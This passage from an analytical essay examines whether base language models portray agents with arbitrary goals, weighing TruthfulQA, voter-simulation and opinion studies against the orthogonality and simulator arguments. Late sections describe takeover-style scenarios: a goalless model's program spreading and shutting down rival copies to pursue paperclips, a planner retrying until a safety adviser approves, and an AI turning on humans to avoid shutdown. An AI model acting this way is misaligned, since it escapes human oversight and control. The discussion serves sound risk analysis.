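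With models as weak as those of the period, though, this would take many runs. If the kind king's plans worked 3% of the time and the cruel king's 2%, each king would need to attempt roughly 3,800 problems for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. In a smaller experiment, both kings would fail nearly every time and would look equally skilled because neither could reliably stack blocks.

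## Testing whether the model was neutral between goals

Comparing the two kings would test whether characters with opposite aims stack blocks equally well. It would leave open whether a base model keeps to a cruel king's goal as reliably as to a kind king's, and what a king wants when the frame doesn't specify a goal.

The published characters don't show that the model was neutral between goals either. Users of GPT-3 and its tuned relatives produced a philanthropist, a lawyer and several superintelligent machines, which is good evidence that the models could portray a range of goals. But people chose all these goals, presumably because they expected interesting results, and they had little reason to publish the characters that didn't work. If a model could portray only one goal in ten and users published only the successes, the collection might look just as varied. Nearly every frame also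 stated a goal, so the collection gives almost no evidence of what the model does without one.

### Familiar, fictional and unprecedented goals

How often a goal comes up in human writing also matters. The training text contains many examples of people pursuing peace, a throne or re-election. A model can therefore write a convincing steward by drawing on other ambitious stewards, without working out what the steward's goal requires.

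AIs that want to escape or rule the world are common in fiction, so a user may credit the prompt for behavior the model would have written anyway. Suppose a machine with no stated goal tries to seize power in 40% of continuations, and this rises to 45% when the prompt says it wants power. A user who sees only the second result may think the prompt worked, but the stated goal added only five percentage points.

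GPT-3 sometimes produced stock fiction even when the prompt didn't ask for a story. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the source of the questions put to Professor Smith, used a list of ordinary trivia questions as the prompt and asked GPT-3 what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow. GPT-3 answered that they follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's stories.

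The most informative goals to test are those with almost no precedent in text, such as owning red buttons or wanting every clock in a town to show a different time. Bostrom's machine that counts grains of sand is a weaker test because philosophers have been writing about it for years. Almost all the published demonstrations described so far use common human aims or stock fictional ones, so they are evidence that the models could play a range of characters mainly for goals that people already write about.

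### Truthful and conspiratorial answers

A test of whether the stated aim makes a difference must vary the aim and count all the results. Lin and colleagues did something close to this with the largest GPT-3, a base model. They asked it 817 questions after each of several prompts, took one answer each time by greedy decoding, and judged the answers without knowing which prompt had produced them.

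Andreas gives 38% as the share of true answers with the ordinary prompt, but Lin and colleagues reported 20.4% in the original paper. The prompt about Professor Smith raised this to 58.1%, a gain of 37.7 percentage points, which may be where the 38% came from.

An answer such as "I have no comment" counts as true, because it asserts nothing false. Lin and colleagues therefore also recorded whether each answer was informative.

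| Prompt | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (the ordinary prompt) | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| No prompt beyond the question | 28.9% | 94.0% | 23.4% |
| Blog post | 35.7% | 86.9% | 24.0% |
| Online chat | 47.5% | 75.0% | 23.3% |
| Professor Smith | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| Conspiracy theorist | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

Professor Smith's advantage over the ordinary prompt came mostly from declining to answer. His prompt told him to reply "I have no comment" unless he was completely certain, and he often did. False answers fell from about 80% to 42%, but the share of answers that were both true and informative rose by only 3.2 points, which could easily be chance. He therefore did much better than the ordinary prompt if his goal was to avoid saying false things, but hardly better if it was to inform people.

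About a third of the character's informative answers were true, compared with less than a fifth under the ordinary prompt. So he seems to have declined to answer more often when he would have been wrong. This suggests that the model had some information about which answers were doubtful, and that the frame led the model to use it.

The conspiracy prompt changed the content of the answers more clearly. It contained three sample exchanges, including one that named the enemies of humanity, but did not describe the speaker or his aims. Asked why it is dangerous to be an organ donor, the character replied that the government would harvest your organs and kill you. The share of true and informative answers fell from 18.2% to 10.9%, a drop too large to attribute to chance with this many questions.

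The chat prompt's result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that the stated aim made the answers more truthful. In this prompt, two strangers finish a friendly online conversation, and one of them then asks the question. Neither says they want to be truthful, yet 47.5% of the answers were true. The gain over the ordinary trivia-list prompt was more than two thirds of Professor Smith's. Comparing only the trivia list and the professor would make his honesty seem responsible for the whole difference, although the kind of document can clearly change the result a great deal.

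The comparison was also biased against the ordinary prompt, because Lin and colleagues had used that prompt to select 437 of the questions, discarding those that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. On the other 380, which they did not filter in this way, the average truth score was 0.28 with the ordinary prompt, 0.60 for Professor Smith and 0.16 for the conspiracy theorist. The three prompts rank in the same order, but the professor's lead is smaller.

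The character described or demonstrated in the prompt changed what GPT-3 asserted. This is better evidence of range than any single transcript, but it doesn't show that the model has no default. With the ordinary prompt, the models tended to repeat popular mistakes on these questions, and larger models did so more. The share of true answers fell from 37.0% in the smallest GPT-3 that Lin and colleagues tested to 20.4% in the largest. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered that you smash a mirror, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Default goals may well also grow stronger with model size.

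### Voters with real backstories

*Out of One, Many*, by Argyle and colleagues, used thousands of closely matched prompts, whereas *TruthfulQA* used a few very different ones. The model was again the base model davinci. Each prompt was a short first-person description built from a real participant's answers in a national election survey. It gave the person's race, gender, age, ideology, party and a few other facts, and ended with "In 2016, I voted for", or the same words for 2012 or 2020. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each main candidate's name, so they had no samples to choose between.

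The candidate to whom GPT-3 gave the higher probability matched the person's reported vote in 85% of cases for 2012, 87% for 2016 and 89% for 2020. The tetrachoric correlations, which estimate how closely two underlying tendencies are related when each is recorded only as one of two outcomes, were 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94. The 2020 result is the most impressive because the training text ended in 2019, before the election.

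Much of this agreement was easy to achieve, however, because the frame named the person's party. Agreement for strong partisans was 97% in all three years, but a rule that everyone votes for their own party would presumably do about as well. For people who leaned towards neither party, agreement was 59%, 62% and 53%, not much better than chance. Argyle and colleagues note that political scientists also find such people hard to predict. But these people's frames also give the least information about what they want, so a default in the model would have the most influence there.

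Over the whole sample, GPT-3 had small partisan biases. It put the Republican share of the two-party vote 1.3 points too low in 2012, 4.5 points too low in 2016 and 6 points too high in 2020. A fixed bias toward one party would not change direction like this. The errors could come from what people were writing about each candidate, though three elections are too few to tell.

The design also deliberately removes one source of a default. Argyle and colleagues point out that people who write on the internet are not a representative sample of voters, so GPT-3 would produce the wrong mixture of people without correction. They therefore took the people from the survey and used GPT-3 only to generate their votes. In terms of the weighted average over possible sources of a text, they set the weights themselves and tested the model's output for each source. The results show that GPT-3 can imitate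 many kinds of voter, but not which kind it would imitate if the prompt didn't specify one.

Later work let language models write the people as well. *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (2024) describes about 10,000 backstories generated this way. Models given these backstories matched the answers in three national surveys more closely than models prompted by simpler methods. The match improved significantly when the researchers chose backstories to fit the population they were studying, which suggests the generated people were not a representative sample. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) extends the backstories into long interviews written by base models. A large, unselected set of these life stories would be a good place to look for default goals, because the model has to give each person goals without being told which ones.

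### Players with stated preferences

Economic games show what somebody wants more directly than votes do, because a player's stated preference implies a particular choice. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) used dictator games, in which one player decides how much money both players get. In one game, that player chooses between 400 for each player and a larger total split unequally. In the original experiment, 52% of the human subjects chose the equal split.

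The first draft of the study used GPT-3 models. A version from February 2026 uses newer ones, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and a DeepSeek model. Each of these played every game 100 times with no stated preference and 100 times with each of three stated preferences: caring only about fairness, only about the total payoff, or only about its own payoff. The prompts are well matched because they differ by only a few words.

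When the players were given a preference, they chose almost exactly as it required. There were a few exceptions. In one game, the equal outcome was also the spiteful one, and two of the models did not choose it even when told to care only about fairness. Without a stated preference, Llama's choices were more selfish, and the other three models mostly chose the outcome with the larger total. None of the four behaved much like the human subjects.

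Each model can therefore pursue a range of goals and also has a default, like the mayor who seeks re-election whenever the prompt gives her no other goal. But developers tuned these models to follow instructions, so the models' near-perfect obedience is probably weak evidence about davinci. The defaults may also come from tuning.

### What base models do when the frame leaves room

The best evidence about base models' defaults concerns opinions. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, with no description of who was answering. As far as the researchers could tell, four of the models were base models, including davinci and ada, the smallest GPT-3 model that OpenAI offered. The researchers compared the probability each model gave to each answer with the answers of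 60 groups of Americans.

Their measure of similarity between a model's answers $D_m$ and a group's answers $D_G$, for a question with $N$ ordered options, is

$$1-\frac{W(D_m,D_G)}{N-1},$$

averaged over all questions. $W$ is the least amount of probability one has to move along the scale of answers, multiplied by how far it moves, to turn one distribution into the other. A score of 1 means the two match exactly.

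The base models came closest to people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. OpenAI's tuned models came closest to liberal, well-educated people with high incomes. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the base models resemble one another because they learned from similar groups of internet writers.

The differences for davinci are small, though. Its similarity to moderates was 0.792, compared with 0.774 for liberals and 0.773 for conservatives. Its similarity to people earning under $30,000 was 0.801, compared with 0.777 for those earning over $100,000. The much smaller ada scored higher than davinci for all of these groups, which is strange if the measure captures how well a model represents people's views.

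A likely explanation is that a model can score well without understanding the question. Suppose 30%, 40%, 20% and 10% of a group choose the four answers to a question, in order. A model that gives each answer a probability of 25%, whatever the question, scores 0.87. It would also tend to be closest to the groups whose answers are most spread out, which may include moderates. Santurkar and colleagues checked that their results held when they reordered the answers and changed the prompt, but this cannot rule out a nearly even spread, which would stay nearly even in any order. So davinci may have seemed moderate partly because it had no definite answer.

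The default also isn't a single character. For each model, Santurkar and colleagues found the group it most resembled overall, then counted how often that group was also the closest on a particular topic. For davinci, this was 56% of the time. Its average opinions would match one group's on guns and quite a different group's on health. We would expect this from a mixture of many writers, and it is some evidence against a base model having one stable outlook.

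Santurkar and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards 22 of the groups, for example by telling the model to pretend to be a Democrat. Most models moved modestly towards the group's opinions, but Ada did not improve. The groups a model had represented badly were still represented worse than the others. For every question, they tried three ways of describing the group and kept whichever brought the model closest to the real answers, so the improvement from any one description was probably even smaller.

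Davinci could match a voter's choice nearly nine times in ten but barely took on a Democrat's opinions, because the two tests were different. Argyle and colleagues gave the model about ten facts on each voter and asked for the vote, which one of those facts nearly settles. Santurkar and colleagues gave it one fact, chose 500 especially contentious questions and compared the whole spread of answers, which is much harder to match. Playing a character with a goal is like predicting the vote when the frame states the goal and the next step is obvious, but more like matching the opinions when the character faces a choice that the frame doesn't cover.

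*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) found a different kind of leaning. It covers 13 versions of open models from five families, from base model to finished assistant. Every base model shifted its answers towards a claim in the prompt, and the shift depended on who made the claim in the same way as in the tuned models built from it. But the base models rarely dropped an earlier answer because a user objected, while all the tuned models did.

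A frame consists of claims about a character, and it works partly because the model defers to claims in the prompt. This deference also lets a questioner change a character's goal by describing it wrongly. That may be why the AI of "Bits of Sand" agreed so readily when James Yu praised its change of heart, though in a tuned model this could also be a trained habit of giving in. To test whether a character keeps its goal, an interviewer should therefore ask open questions and avoid stating what the character now believes.

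The default can also include what kind of being is speaking. After the trivia prompt, Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 whether it was a human, and it answered yes. It also denied being a bird. Since humans wrote nearly all the training text, a speaker the prompt doesn't describe is most likely to be human, and likely to want what humans want.

None of these results measures goals directly. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) comes closer with a test for intention. The researchers give a model a situation and record its choice, then change the situation so that the outcome of that choice will happen anyway. For example, if a user reports a heart attack and the model tells them to call an ambulance, the researchers add that an ambulance is already on its way. If the model chose its answer in order to get an ambulance there, it should now say something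 else, such as to take aspirin.

Multiple-choice versions of this test measured whether models would choose unethical means to an end. In one, the user wants a better job, but the only suitable one belongs to their boss, and the options include spreading rumours about the boss. The base versions of Llama scored close to 0.25, which is what random choices would give. They may have failed to connect the options with the situation, and a model that chooses at random looks neutral in nearly any test, so the score doesn't show that they were neutral about spreading rumours. In a related test of helpful and harmless intentions, adding worked examples to the prompt brought some base models up to the level of their tuned versions, so their scores without examples had understated what they could do.

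### A fair test

A test of neutrality therefore has to include prompts with and without a stated goal, keep every sample, and use a model good enough to pursue at least some goals reliably. Suppose a researcher picks 20 goals in advance, including common human aims, stock fictional ones, and ones with almost no precedent. For each goal, the base model generates 50 continuations at a temperature of 1. The researcher doesn't use a top-p limit, penalties or best-of ranking, because these can hide unlikely goals.

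In matched frames, Ada Finch has the same age, town, money and intelligence whether she wants red buttons or a seat on the council, and the phrases that state the goals should be about equally long. Five different frames with ten samples each would be better than one frame with 50 samples, because the result from one frame could depend on a single sentence that happens to suggest a comedy, and more samples would only measure that sentence's effect more precisely.

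Someone who doesn't know the researcher's hypothesis then reads each continuation without its frame and decides which of the 20 goals, if any, the character is pursuing. Argyle and colleagues used a similar method in another part of their study. They had GPT-3 list four words that a given person would use to describe a party's supporters, then asked people to guess the party of whoever wrote each list. The guesses were right 53% of the time for GPT-3's lists and 60% for lists by real people, compared with 33% for random guessing.

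Recognising the goal isn't quite enough, because a scorer can identify it from a continuation full of red buttons even if Finch does nothing to get them. The scorer should also record whether anything she does brings the goal closer. Ward and colleagues' method would help here, by adding a second version of the frame in which Finch already owns every red button in the world. If she still crosses the road to ask for the tailor's jar, the continuation follows what collectors usually do, whether or not she has anything left to gain.

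The scorer should also sort failures by type. A text without Finch counts against the frame. If she appears but starts looking for a husband instead of pursuing her stated goal, the scorer should record the new goal, because the goals that characters drift towards are direct evidence of a default. Drift towards greed, love or revenge would not be surprising, but it would be interesting if characters with very different stated goals all drifted towards the same one.

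Researchers can get a baseline by running the same frames without a stated goal. If 20 of 50 machines seek power when given no goal, and 20 of 50 seek it when told to, the comparison shows no effect from stating the goal. Because there is no agreed list of goals, researchers can report the model's default goal and its strength, but not how far that default departs from perfect neutrality.

Fifty samples are enough to see large effects and too few for much else. Suppose none of the 50 continuations pursues the goal. The highest true rate $r$ that is still reasonably compatible with this, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

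$$(1-r)^{50}=0.05,$$

which gives $r\approx 0.058$, or about 6%. A goal that scores zero may therefore still be within the model's range. Even at a true rate of 3%, a user who drew 30 continuations would have a 60% chance of finding at least one that worked, and could publish it.

Now suppose that characters keep to one goal in 80% of samples and to another in 60%. The standard error of the difference is

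$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{50}+\frac{0.6\times0.4}{50}}\approx 0.089,$$

so the gap of 0.20 is about 2.2 standard errors. That would pass the usual threshold of 1.96 if these were the only two goals. But 20 goals make 190 pairs, and if the model kept to all of them equally well, nine or ten pairs would still pass by chance. Someone looking through the results afterwards would have no trouble finding a story to explain them.

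The simplest correction divides the 5% error rate by 190, which raises the threshold to about 3.65 standard errors. With 50 samples per goal, a gap must be about 33 points to pass that threshold, such as 80% against 47%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 80% and 60%, the researcher would need about 200 samples per goal.

It is more efficient to run fewer tests. One overall test can check whether all 20 rates could be equal, and a comparison planned in advance can check whether the model does worse with unprecedented goals than with common human ones. The researcher should treat each goal as one observation in that comparison. Seven unprecedented goals with 50 samples each don't provide 350 independent pieces of evidence about unprecedented goals, because one of the seven might be badly worded, which could affect all 50 of its samples.

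Finding no significant difference would not establish neutrality either, since a small or noisy experiment often misses a real one. The researcher could decide beforehand what size of gap would matter, say ten points, and then check whether the data rule out anything larger. This takes even more samples, but generating them is cheap compared with judging them. Argyle and colleagues spent $29 on GPT-3 for the word lists but hired 2,873 people to judge them, even though each list was only four words long.

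## What prompted characters prove about intelligence and goals

Suppose a fair test had found that davinci pursues all 20 goals equally well. This would be a result about one network from 2020, whereas the orthogonality thesis covers every possible agent, including some far more intelligent than any person. Getting from the steward and the button collector to the thesis takes an argument:

1. A model trained to predict text can portray an agent with more or less any goal.
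2. The portrayed agent can be as capable as the model allows.
3. If something carries out what the portrayed agent decides, the result is a real agent with that goal.
4. Extremely capable predictors are possible.
5. So extremely capable agents with more or less any goal are possible.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the demonstrations support some premises much better than others. They are good evidence that the models could portray characters with the goals people tried, most of which had plenty of precedent in human writing. *Simulators* gives a reason to expect the same for unfamiliar goals, which is that a model that has learned how words combine can interpret a combination it has never seen, such as a woman who wants every red button in the world. This seems right, though interpreting a goal is easier than working out what it requires. A goal that takes 5,000 words to state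 also doesn't fit into GPT-3's context window.

The evidence on capability is much weaker, because the models planned badly when researchers gave them tasks they could fail. The demonstrations also provide almost no evidence about whether extremely capable predictors are possible.

The step from a portrayed agent to a real one is mostly conceptual. *Agentic GPT simulations*, a forum essay that describes itself as highly speculative, claims that a simulation of an intelligent agent "is no different to the agent itself". Many simulations differ from the real thing, as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. But a simulated chess player makes real chess moves, and giving orders is more like chess than like weather. If someone sends the steward's letter offering a guard money, the guard receives a real offer.

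A single letter isn't enough to produce an agent, though. The guard's answer has to go back into the prompt, and the steward's next letter has to depend on it. The essay also claims that simulations of conscious people would be conscious, but that needs a separate argument and doesn't affect the orthogonality thesis.

### The prediction orthogonality thesis

In September 2022, Janus combined the claims about portrayal and capability into the prediction orthogonality thesis. Suppose a single number $c$ could measure how well an agent pursues its goal, and let $K(M)$ be the power of a model $M$ whose objective is prediction. The thesis is then

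$$\forall g\;\;\forall c\le K(M)\;\;\exists\,\text{prompt}:\; M \text{ simulates an agent with goal } g \text{ and competence } c.$$

For every goal and every level of competence up to the model's limit, some prompt produces an agent with that goal and competence. There is no lower limit because, as Janus points out, a smarter predictor can still predict stupid systems. The characters of 2020 include plenty of incompetent ones, but it is hard to tell from a transcript whether the model was portraying an incompetent character or just portraying the character poorly.

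The upper limit is harder to interpret. A model may be much better at continuing chess games than at stacking blocks, so its power depends on what the goal requires. If the limit can also differ between equally hard goals, the thesis is compatible with a model that plays kind kings well and cruel kings badly. If it can't, the thesis implies that a model is equally skilled at pursuing equally hard goals, and the demonstrations provide almost no evidence for that.

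Some later writers left the limit out. Bereska and Gavves (2023), in *Taming Simulators*, restate the thesis as a hypothesis about agents with any degree of optimality. Taken literally, their version implies that GPT-2 could simulate a brilliant general. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which considers how people might use powerful predictors, cites the original version and calls it "basically right".

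Janus also assumes that the network is inner-aligned, meaning that it has adopted the objective it was trained for, in this case prediction. A network could instead predict well during training while having some other aim, and later portray certain characters badly because of it. Janus acknowledges that the thesis may fail for such a network. Assuming inner alignment is close to assuming that the network has no goal of its own, so the thesis cannot be used to prove that it has none.

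### Circular and independent support

Janus derives the prediction orthogonality thesis from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. If agents can combine any level of intelligence with any goal, and predicting agents is possible in principle, then a good enough predictor can simulate all these combinations. The derivation is reasonable, but using its result to support Bostrom's thesis would be circular.

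The demonstrations can avoid circular reasoning because they are observations. A reader doesn't have to accept Bostrom's thesis to see that a model wrote as a philanthropist and then as a machine that wants to end the universe. But intelligent people with opposite aims have always existed, so it is fair to ask what GPT-3 adds.

Prompting a base model allows a cleaner comparison than studying people does. A kind person and a cruel one differ in their brains, their upbringing and much else, so it is hard to tell whether their intelligence depends on their goals. With davinci, the user can change a character's goals by changing one sentence of the prompt, while all 175 billion parameters stay the same. This is independent evidence that the same knowledge can serve opposite aims.

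It should not do much to persuade people who reject the orthogonality thesis, however. Armstrong's opponents think that any *sufficiently* intelligent being would behave morally, and GPT-3's characters are nowhere near that level. A philosopher who expects goals to converge only among extremely intelligent beings would expect cruel stewards from GPT-3, just as Bostrom would. Suppose someone gives the two views equal probability, and thinks the transcripts were 95% likely if Bostrom is right and 90% likely if goals converge. Bayes' rule then gives Bostrom's view a probability of

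$$\frac{0.5\times0.95}{0.5\times0.95+0.5\times0.90}\approx 0.51.$$

The demonstrations are more relevant to the cruder view that every increase in intelligence brings some decency. On that view, cruel characters should be slightly less competent than kind ones even at GPT-3's level. Having a cruel king and a kind king stack the same blocks would be a good test of this, but the published transcripts don't compare matched characters.

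### The network, the character and the whole system

Someone who believes in convergence could also object that the demonstrations contain no intelligent agent with a cruel goal. The steward wants the throne but has no knowledge apart from the network's, and the network doesn't have that goal.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) makes a similar distinction between model and character. It calls the combination of a base model, the sampling loop and the user interface a simulator. It argues that the simulator has no agency, beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, whereas a character can appear to have all of these. This fits Chalmers's comparison of the model to a chameleon. Janus adds that a story also implies an author, whose intentions may differ from the character's. The steward wants the throne, but the implied author may want a tragedy in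 which the steward fails to get it.

A character's goal can also be less definite than a person's. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with a game of Twenty Questions in which a chatbot agrees to think of an object for the user to guess. The chatbot does not choose an object, but gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits the answers equally well.

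The steward's motive is equally undetermined when the frame doesn't state one. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could fix its object by writing it in a hidden note, and the same method could fix the steward's motive.

Shanahan and colleagues also describe a case in which a character's goal would show in his behaviour. A base model is prompted to play a car dealer who overcharges gullible buyers. One buyer knows the car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. To deceive both, the dealer has to lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage. A model that was just making things up would do this only by chance. If the lies reliably matched what each buyer didn't know, the goal of deceiving buyers would be a good explanation of them. Shanahan and colleagues did not run this experiment, but it would be easy to run.

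The best candidate for a real agent is the whole system, including the network, the prompt containing the goal, the loop that feeds results back, and whatever carries out the actions. This system has both the knowledge and the goal, which answers the objection from the believer in convergence. Its actions can also have real effects, since a buyer who sends money to the dealer loses it even if the dealer is only a character. Shanahan and colleagues accept that once role-play affects the world through tools such as email, the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look "a little moot".

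But most of the demonstrations had no such system around the character. James Yu's machines, for example, only answered his questions. These demonstrations show that a model could produce the goal-directed talk an agent needs, but not whether the agent would have worked.

### A player behind the roles

The system could have the character's goal while the network has a different one. Janus reports Gwern Branwen's remark that long-time users of GPT come to see it as an agent interested only in playing many roles. Taken literally, this means the network has its own goal, which it can pursue through any character.

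Janus replies that GPT roleplays without being a roleplayer. Calling GPT an agent that values correct prediction is like calling physics an agent that cares only about moving the universe according to its laws, which adds nothing to the laws. The description can also lead to wrong predictions about GPT, because such an agent would presumably try to make text easier to predict, improve itself and avoid being shut down. Janus would not expect GPT to do any of this, and had seen no evidence of a player behind the characters.

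Scott Alexander agrees in *Janus Simulators* that GPT isn't an agent. He notes that a person who had to predict a text as accurately as possible might call a librarian. A base model doesn't do anything like that, but it never had that option in training, so this is weak evidence about what it would do if it could.

Janus and Gwern may have disagreed less than this suggests. After talking to Gwern, Janus added a footnote saying that Gwern's view was closer to treating physics as an agent that minimises free energy, a principle also used to describe self-organising systems. Janus thought this might imply that a model of a changing world has to learn the same kind of optimising thought that agents use. That could be true even if there is no player.

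*Agentic GPT simulations* proposes a test for a player that wants easy predictions. Such a model might respond to every prompt with a string of zeros. The first zeros would be bad predictions, but after enough of them the rest of the text would be very easy to predict.

Training does not reward this strategy. Suppose the next word in a training text is "the", and the network would normally give it a probability of 0.2, for a loss of $-\log_2 0.2$, or about 2.3 bits. If the network shifts probability to a zero instead and leaves "the" with a probability of 0.02, the loss rises to about 5.6 bits. The training text still continues with "the", not with a string of zeros that would be easy to predict.

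davinci's repetitive loops look a little like this strategy, but they have a simpler explanation. A phrase that has just come up several times is likely to come up again, so the model can enter a loop by choosing likely words all the way. A player would have to write something unlikely first for the sake of what came later.

Training does reward a model for preparing for later text, a qualification to Janus's argument that Janus gives in a footnote and Alex Turner raises in a comment on the essay. As the network processes a word, it computes information that it uses again when predicting later words, and training adjusts this information to improve those later predictions. But the words in the training text are already fixed, so training does not reward changing them.

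Other kinds of training can reward a model for avoiding what it does badly. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network generates samples and a second tries to tell them from real ones. Janus mentions a GAN that generates anime pictures and always hides the characters' hands. Hands are hard to draw, and the generator can avoid them because it determines what each picture shows. A text model trained this way might steer conversations away from topics that would expose it as a machine, and Janus would be willing to call it an agent that wants to roleplay accurately.

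Reinforcement learning from human feedback also scores text the model generated, so the argument against a player does not apply to every tuned model. *The persona selection model*, a 2026 account of tuned assistants from Anthropic, describes two opposing views. In one, an outer agent uses the assistant as a mask for its own ends. In the other, the network is more like a neutral operating system running a simulation, and the assistant is a person in that simulation. Anthropic is unsure how much of a model's behaviour the assistant's character explains.

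Saying that a model only predicts text does not settle whether it has goals, even for a base model. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that people are also predictors at one level of description, since they predict what their senses will receive next. People still have goals. Janus's argument is better than simply saying that models predict text, because it considers which behaviour the training rewarded. But it is still an argument about incentives, and nobody has confirmed it by examining davinci for a goal.

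### Predictor or simulator

Janus chose the word "simulator" for something that plays roles with no actor behind them. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, rejects both this word and "imitator". He mainly argues that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by the primes. Whoever wrote "8633, 89, 97" only had to multiply 89 by 97, but a model that has read only as far as "8633" has to factorise it to predict what comes next.

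Human errors work similarly. Yudkowsky points out that an actress who plays you and correctly guesses which mistakes you will make isn't necessarily as error-prone as you are. Someone who saw only the performance could badly underestimate her.

This helps the argument for the orthogonality thesis in one respect, because it suggests that the intelligence of the people who wrote the training text does not limit how capable a predictor can be. It also makes transcripts worse evidence about the network. Yudkowsky thinks it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do, since their training task is different and harder. If a model writes a steward with recognisably human ambitions, we therefore learn little about what is going on inside the model.

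Commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* mostly accept that prediction can require superhuman intelligence, but several dispute Yudkowsky's argument for it. One objects that he argues that the *training task* is prediction and then concludes that GPTs *are* predictors. This criticism is fair, and it matters for goals because a network trained on a task need not have that task as its aim. Another commenter agrees with the broader conclusion but thinks that calling the task harder than being a human is an invalid step. Yudkowsky's defenders take him to mean only that training keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, and he confirmed that reading.

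Some people also defended the word "simulator". A reply to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* says that people use "GPT" to mean two things and that "simulator" is right for one of them. In a comment on *Simulators*, Charlie Steiner explains that the word can be right if the text being sampled is the state of the simulated world and GPT supplies the rule that takes it to the next state. The mistake, according to Steiner, is to think that GPT contains a representation of the Earth and moves it forward in time to predict what somebody will write.

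Oliver Habryka still considers the essay's core thesis wrong, partly because readers have drawn confident conclusions from it about what happens inside models. For example, some have ruled out that a base model could have any awareness of its own situation. Rohin Shah defends the idea as a rule of thumb, in which one guesses how a base model will continue a prompt by asking which real process most likely produced the prompt and what that process would write next. He admits that the rule fails for things the model can't do, such as factorising very large numbers.

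Steiner's reading seems best, and it removes most of the disagreement. "Simulator" describes what happens when someone runs the loop, while "predictor" describes what the network was trained to do. We can't tell from either word whether the network has a goal of its own.

### Harm from a model that wants nothing

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a story with commentary by Veedrac, argues that people shouldn't be reassured by the network's lack of a goal. The model in the story is a tuned text predictor with better intuition than any human ever. It has no goals and keeps no memories between uses.

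A user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program. The program prompts the same model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each one, and runs the code. The user reads the program and decides not to run it.

Veedrac then describes what might have happened otherwise. The code could crash or place a lot of unwanted orders. But one copy of the model might also write a better version of the program to fix the poor coordination between copies. That version could spread to other machines, record which ideas worked and shut down less organised copies. The system would then pursue paperclips relentlessly, even though the model had only continued the texts it received and its parameters had not changed. Veedrac concludes that a few badly written scripts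 can make a system an agent, as long as they keep querying something very capable.

Veedrac's scenario is much like Armstrong's predictor outside the universe, and it makes the step from a portrayed agent to a real one easier to imagine. It is weaker as evidence because Veedrac assumed a model far more capable than GPT-3 and made up the results. A commenter on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* also disputes the underlying idea that agency is independent of the power to optimise, calling it clearly false on any reasonable definition of the two.

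The commenter has a point, because the model had to work out what running the program would achieve in order to suggest it. Veedrac concedes that this involves some of the reasoning about consequences that agents do. A model without goals can still contain much of what an agent needs, but having a goal of its own would make a difference. The user in the story has no trouble refusing to run the program, and Veedrac accepts that refusing would be harder if the model had the goal of getting it run.

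### Understanding an aim and having it

GPT-3 also led some people to a more hopeful conclusion about the paperclip scenario. In one version, a machine told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into them because it doesn't understand what people really want. GPT-3 seemed to understand people fairly well. So perhaps a future system could describe each plan to a simulated human with good judgment and ask for approval before acting, without anyone first having to write down a complete theory of ethics.

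The usual reply is that the machine in the scenario may understand people perfectly well and still not care, and the demonstrations support this. The AI in Yu's "Decipher" follows his moral objections closely enough to answer them, yet continues to defend destroying the universe. The same network can write a wise adviser or a machine that knows what the adviser would say and ignores it. Understanding people makes both characters more convincing, and which one appears depends on the frame.

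But the hopeful proposal relies on people building a system that can't act without the simulated adviser's approval, not on the machine caring. GPT-3 is modest evidence that a model can learn from text what such an adviser needs to know, which many people had expected to be a hard part of the problem. People would still have to make the adviser reliable and ensure that the system can't bypass its approval.

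The reliability would have to be very high if the system could keep revising a rejected plan. Suppose the adviser wrongly approves a harmful plan one time in a hundred, and the system tries 300 versions. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one version gets through is

$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 95\%.$$

The same selection effect made selected transcripts look so good, but here it favours the adviser's mistakes. A search that continues until something is approved is enough to cause this, even if the system has no ill will.

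### Possible agents and likely ones

Even if all its premises were true, the argument would show only that capable agents with strange or cruel goals are possible. How likely anyone is to build one depends on what developers train, what users ask for and what the model does when nobody specifies a goal. The demonstrations are especially poor evidence of how likely this is, because users chose the goals.

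The goals that models lean towards without being asked could matter more than the ones users request. In a made-up example, a system that can act in the world runs a million times. Users state a destructive goal in ten runs, and the character pursues it in five of them. Users leave the goal open in 900,000 runs, and the character adopts a destructive one in only one of every 10,000, or 90 runs in total. Examples of characters pursuing destructive goals on request can therefore miss most of the risk.

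Familiar stories may affect these leanings, and Shanahan and colleagues single out the one about an AI that turns on humans to save itself. A prompt that mentions an AI and a threat to shut it down could be enough to produce this character, even without a stated goal. The familiarity of the story makes such a character more likely than one that collects red buttons, even if the model could play both equally well.

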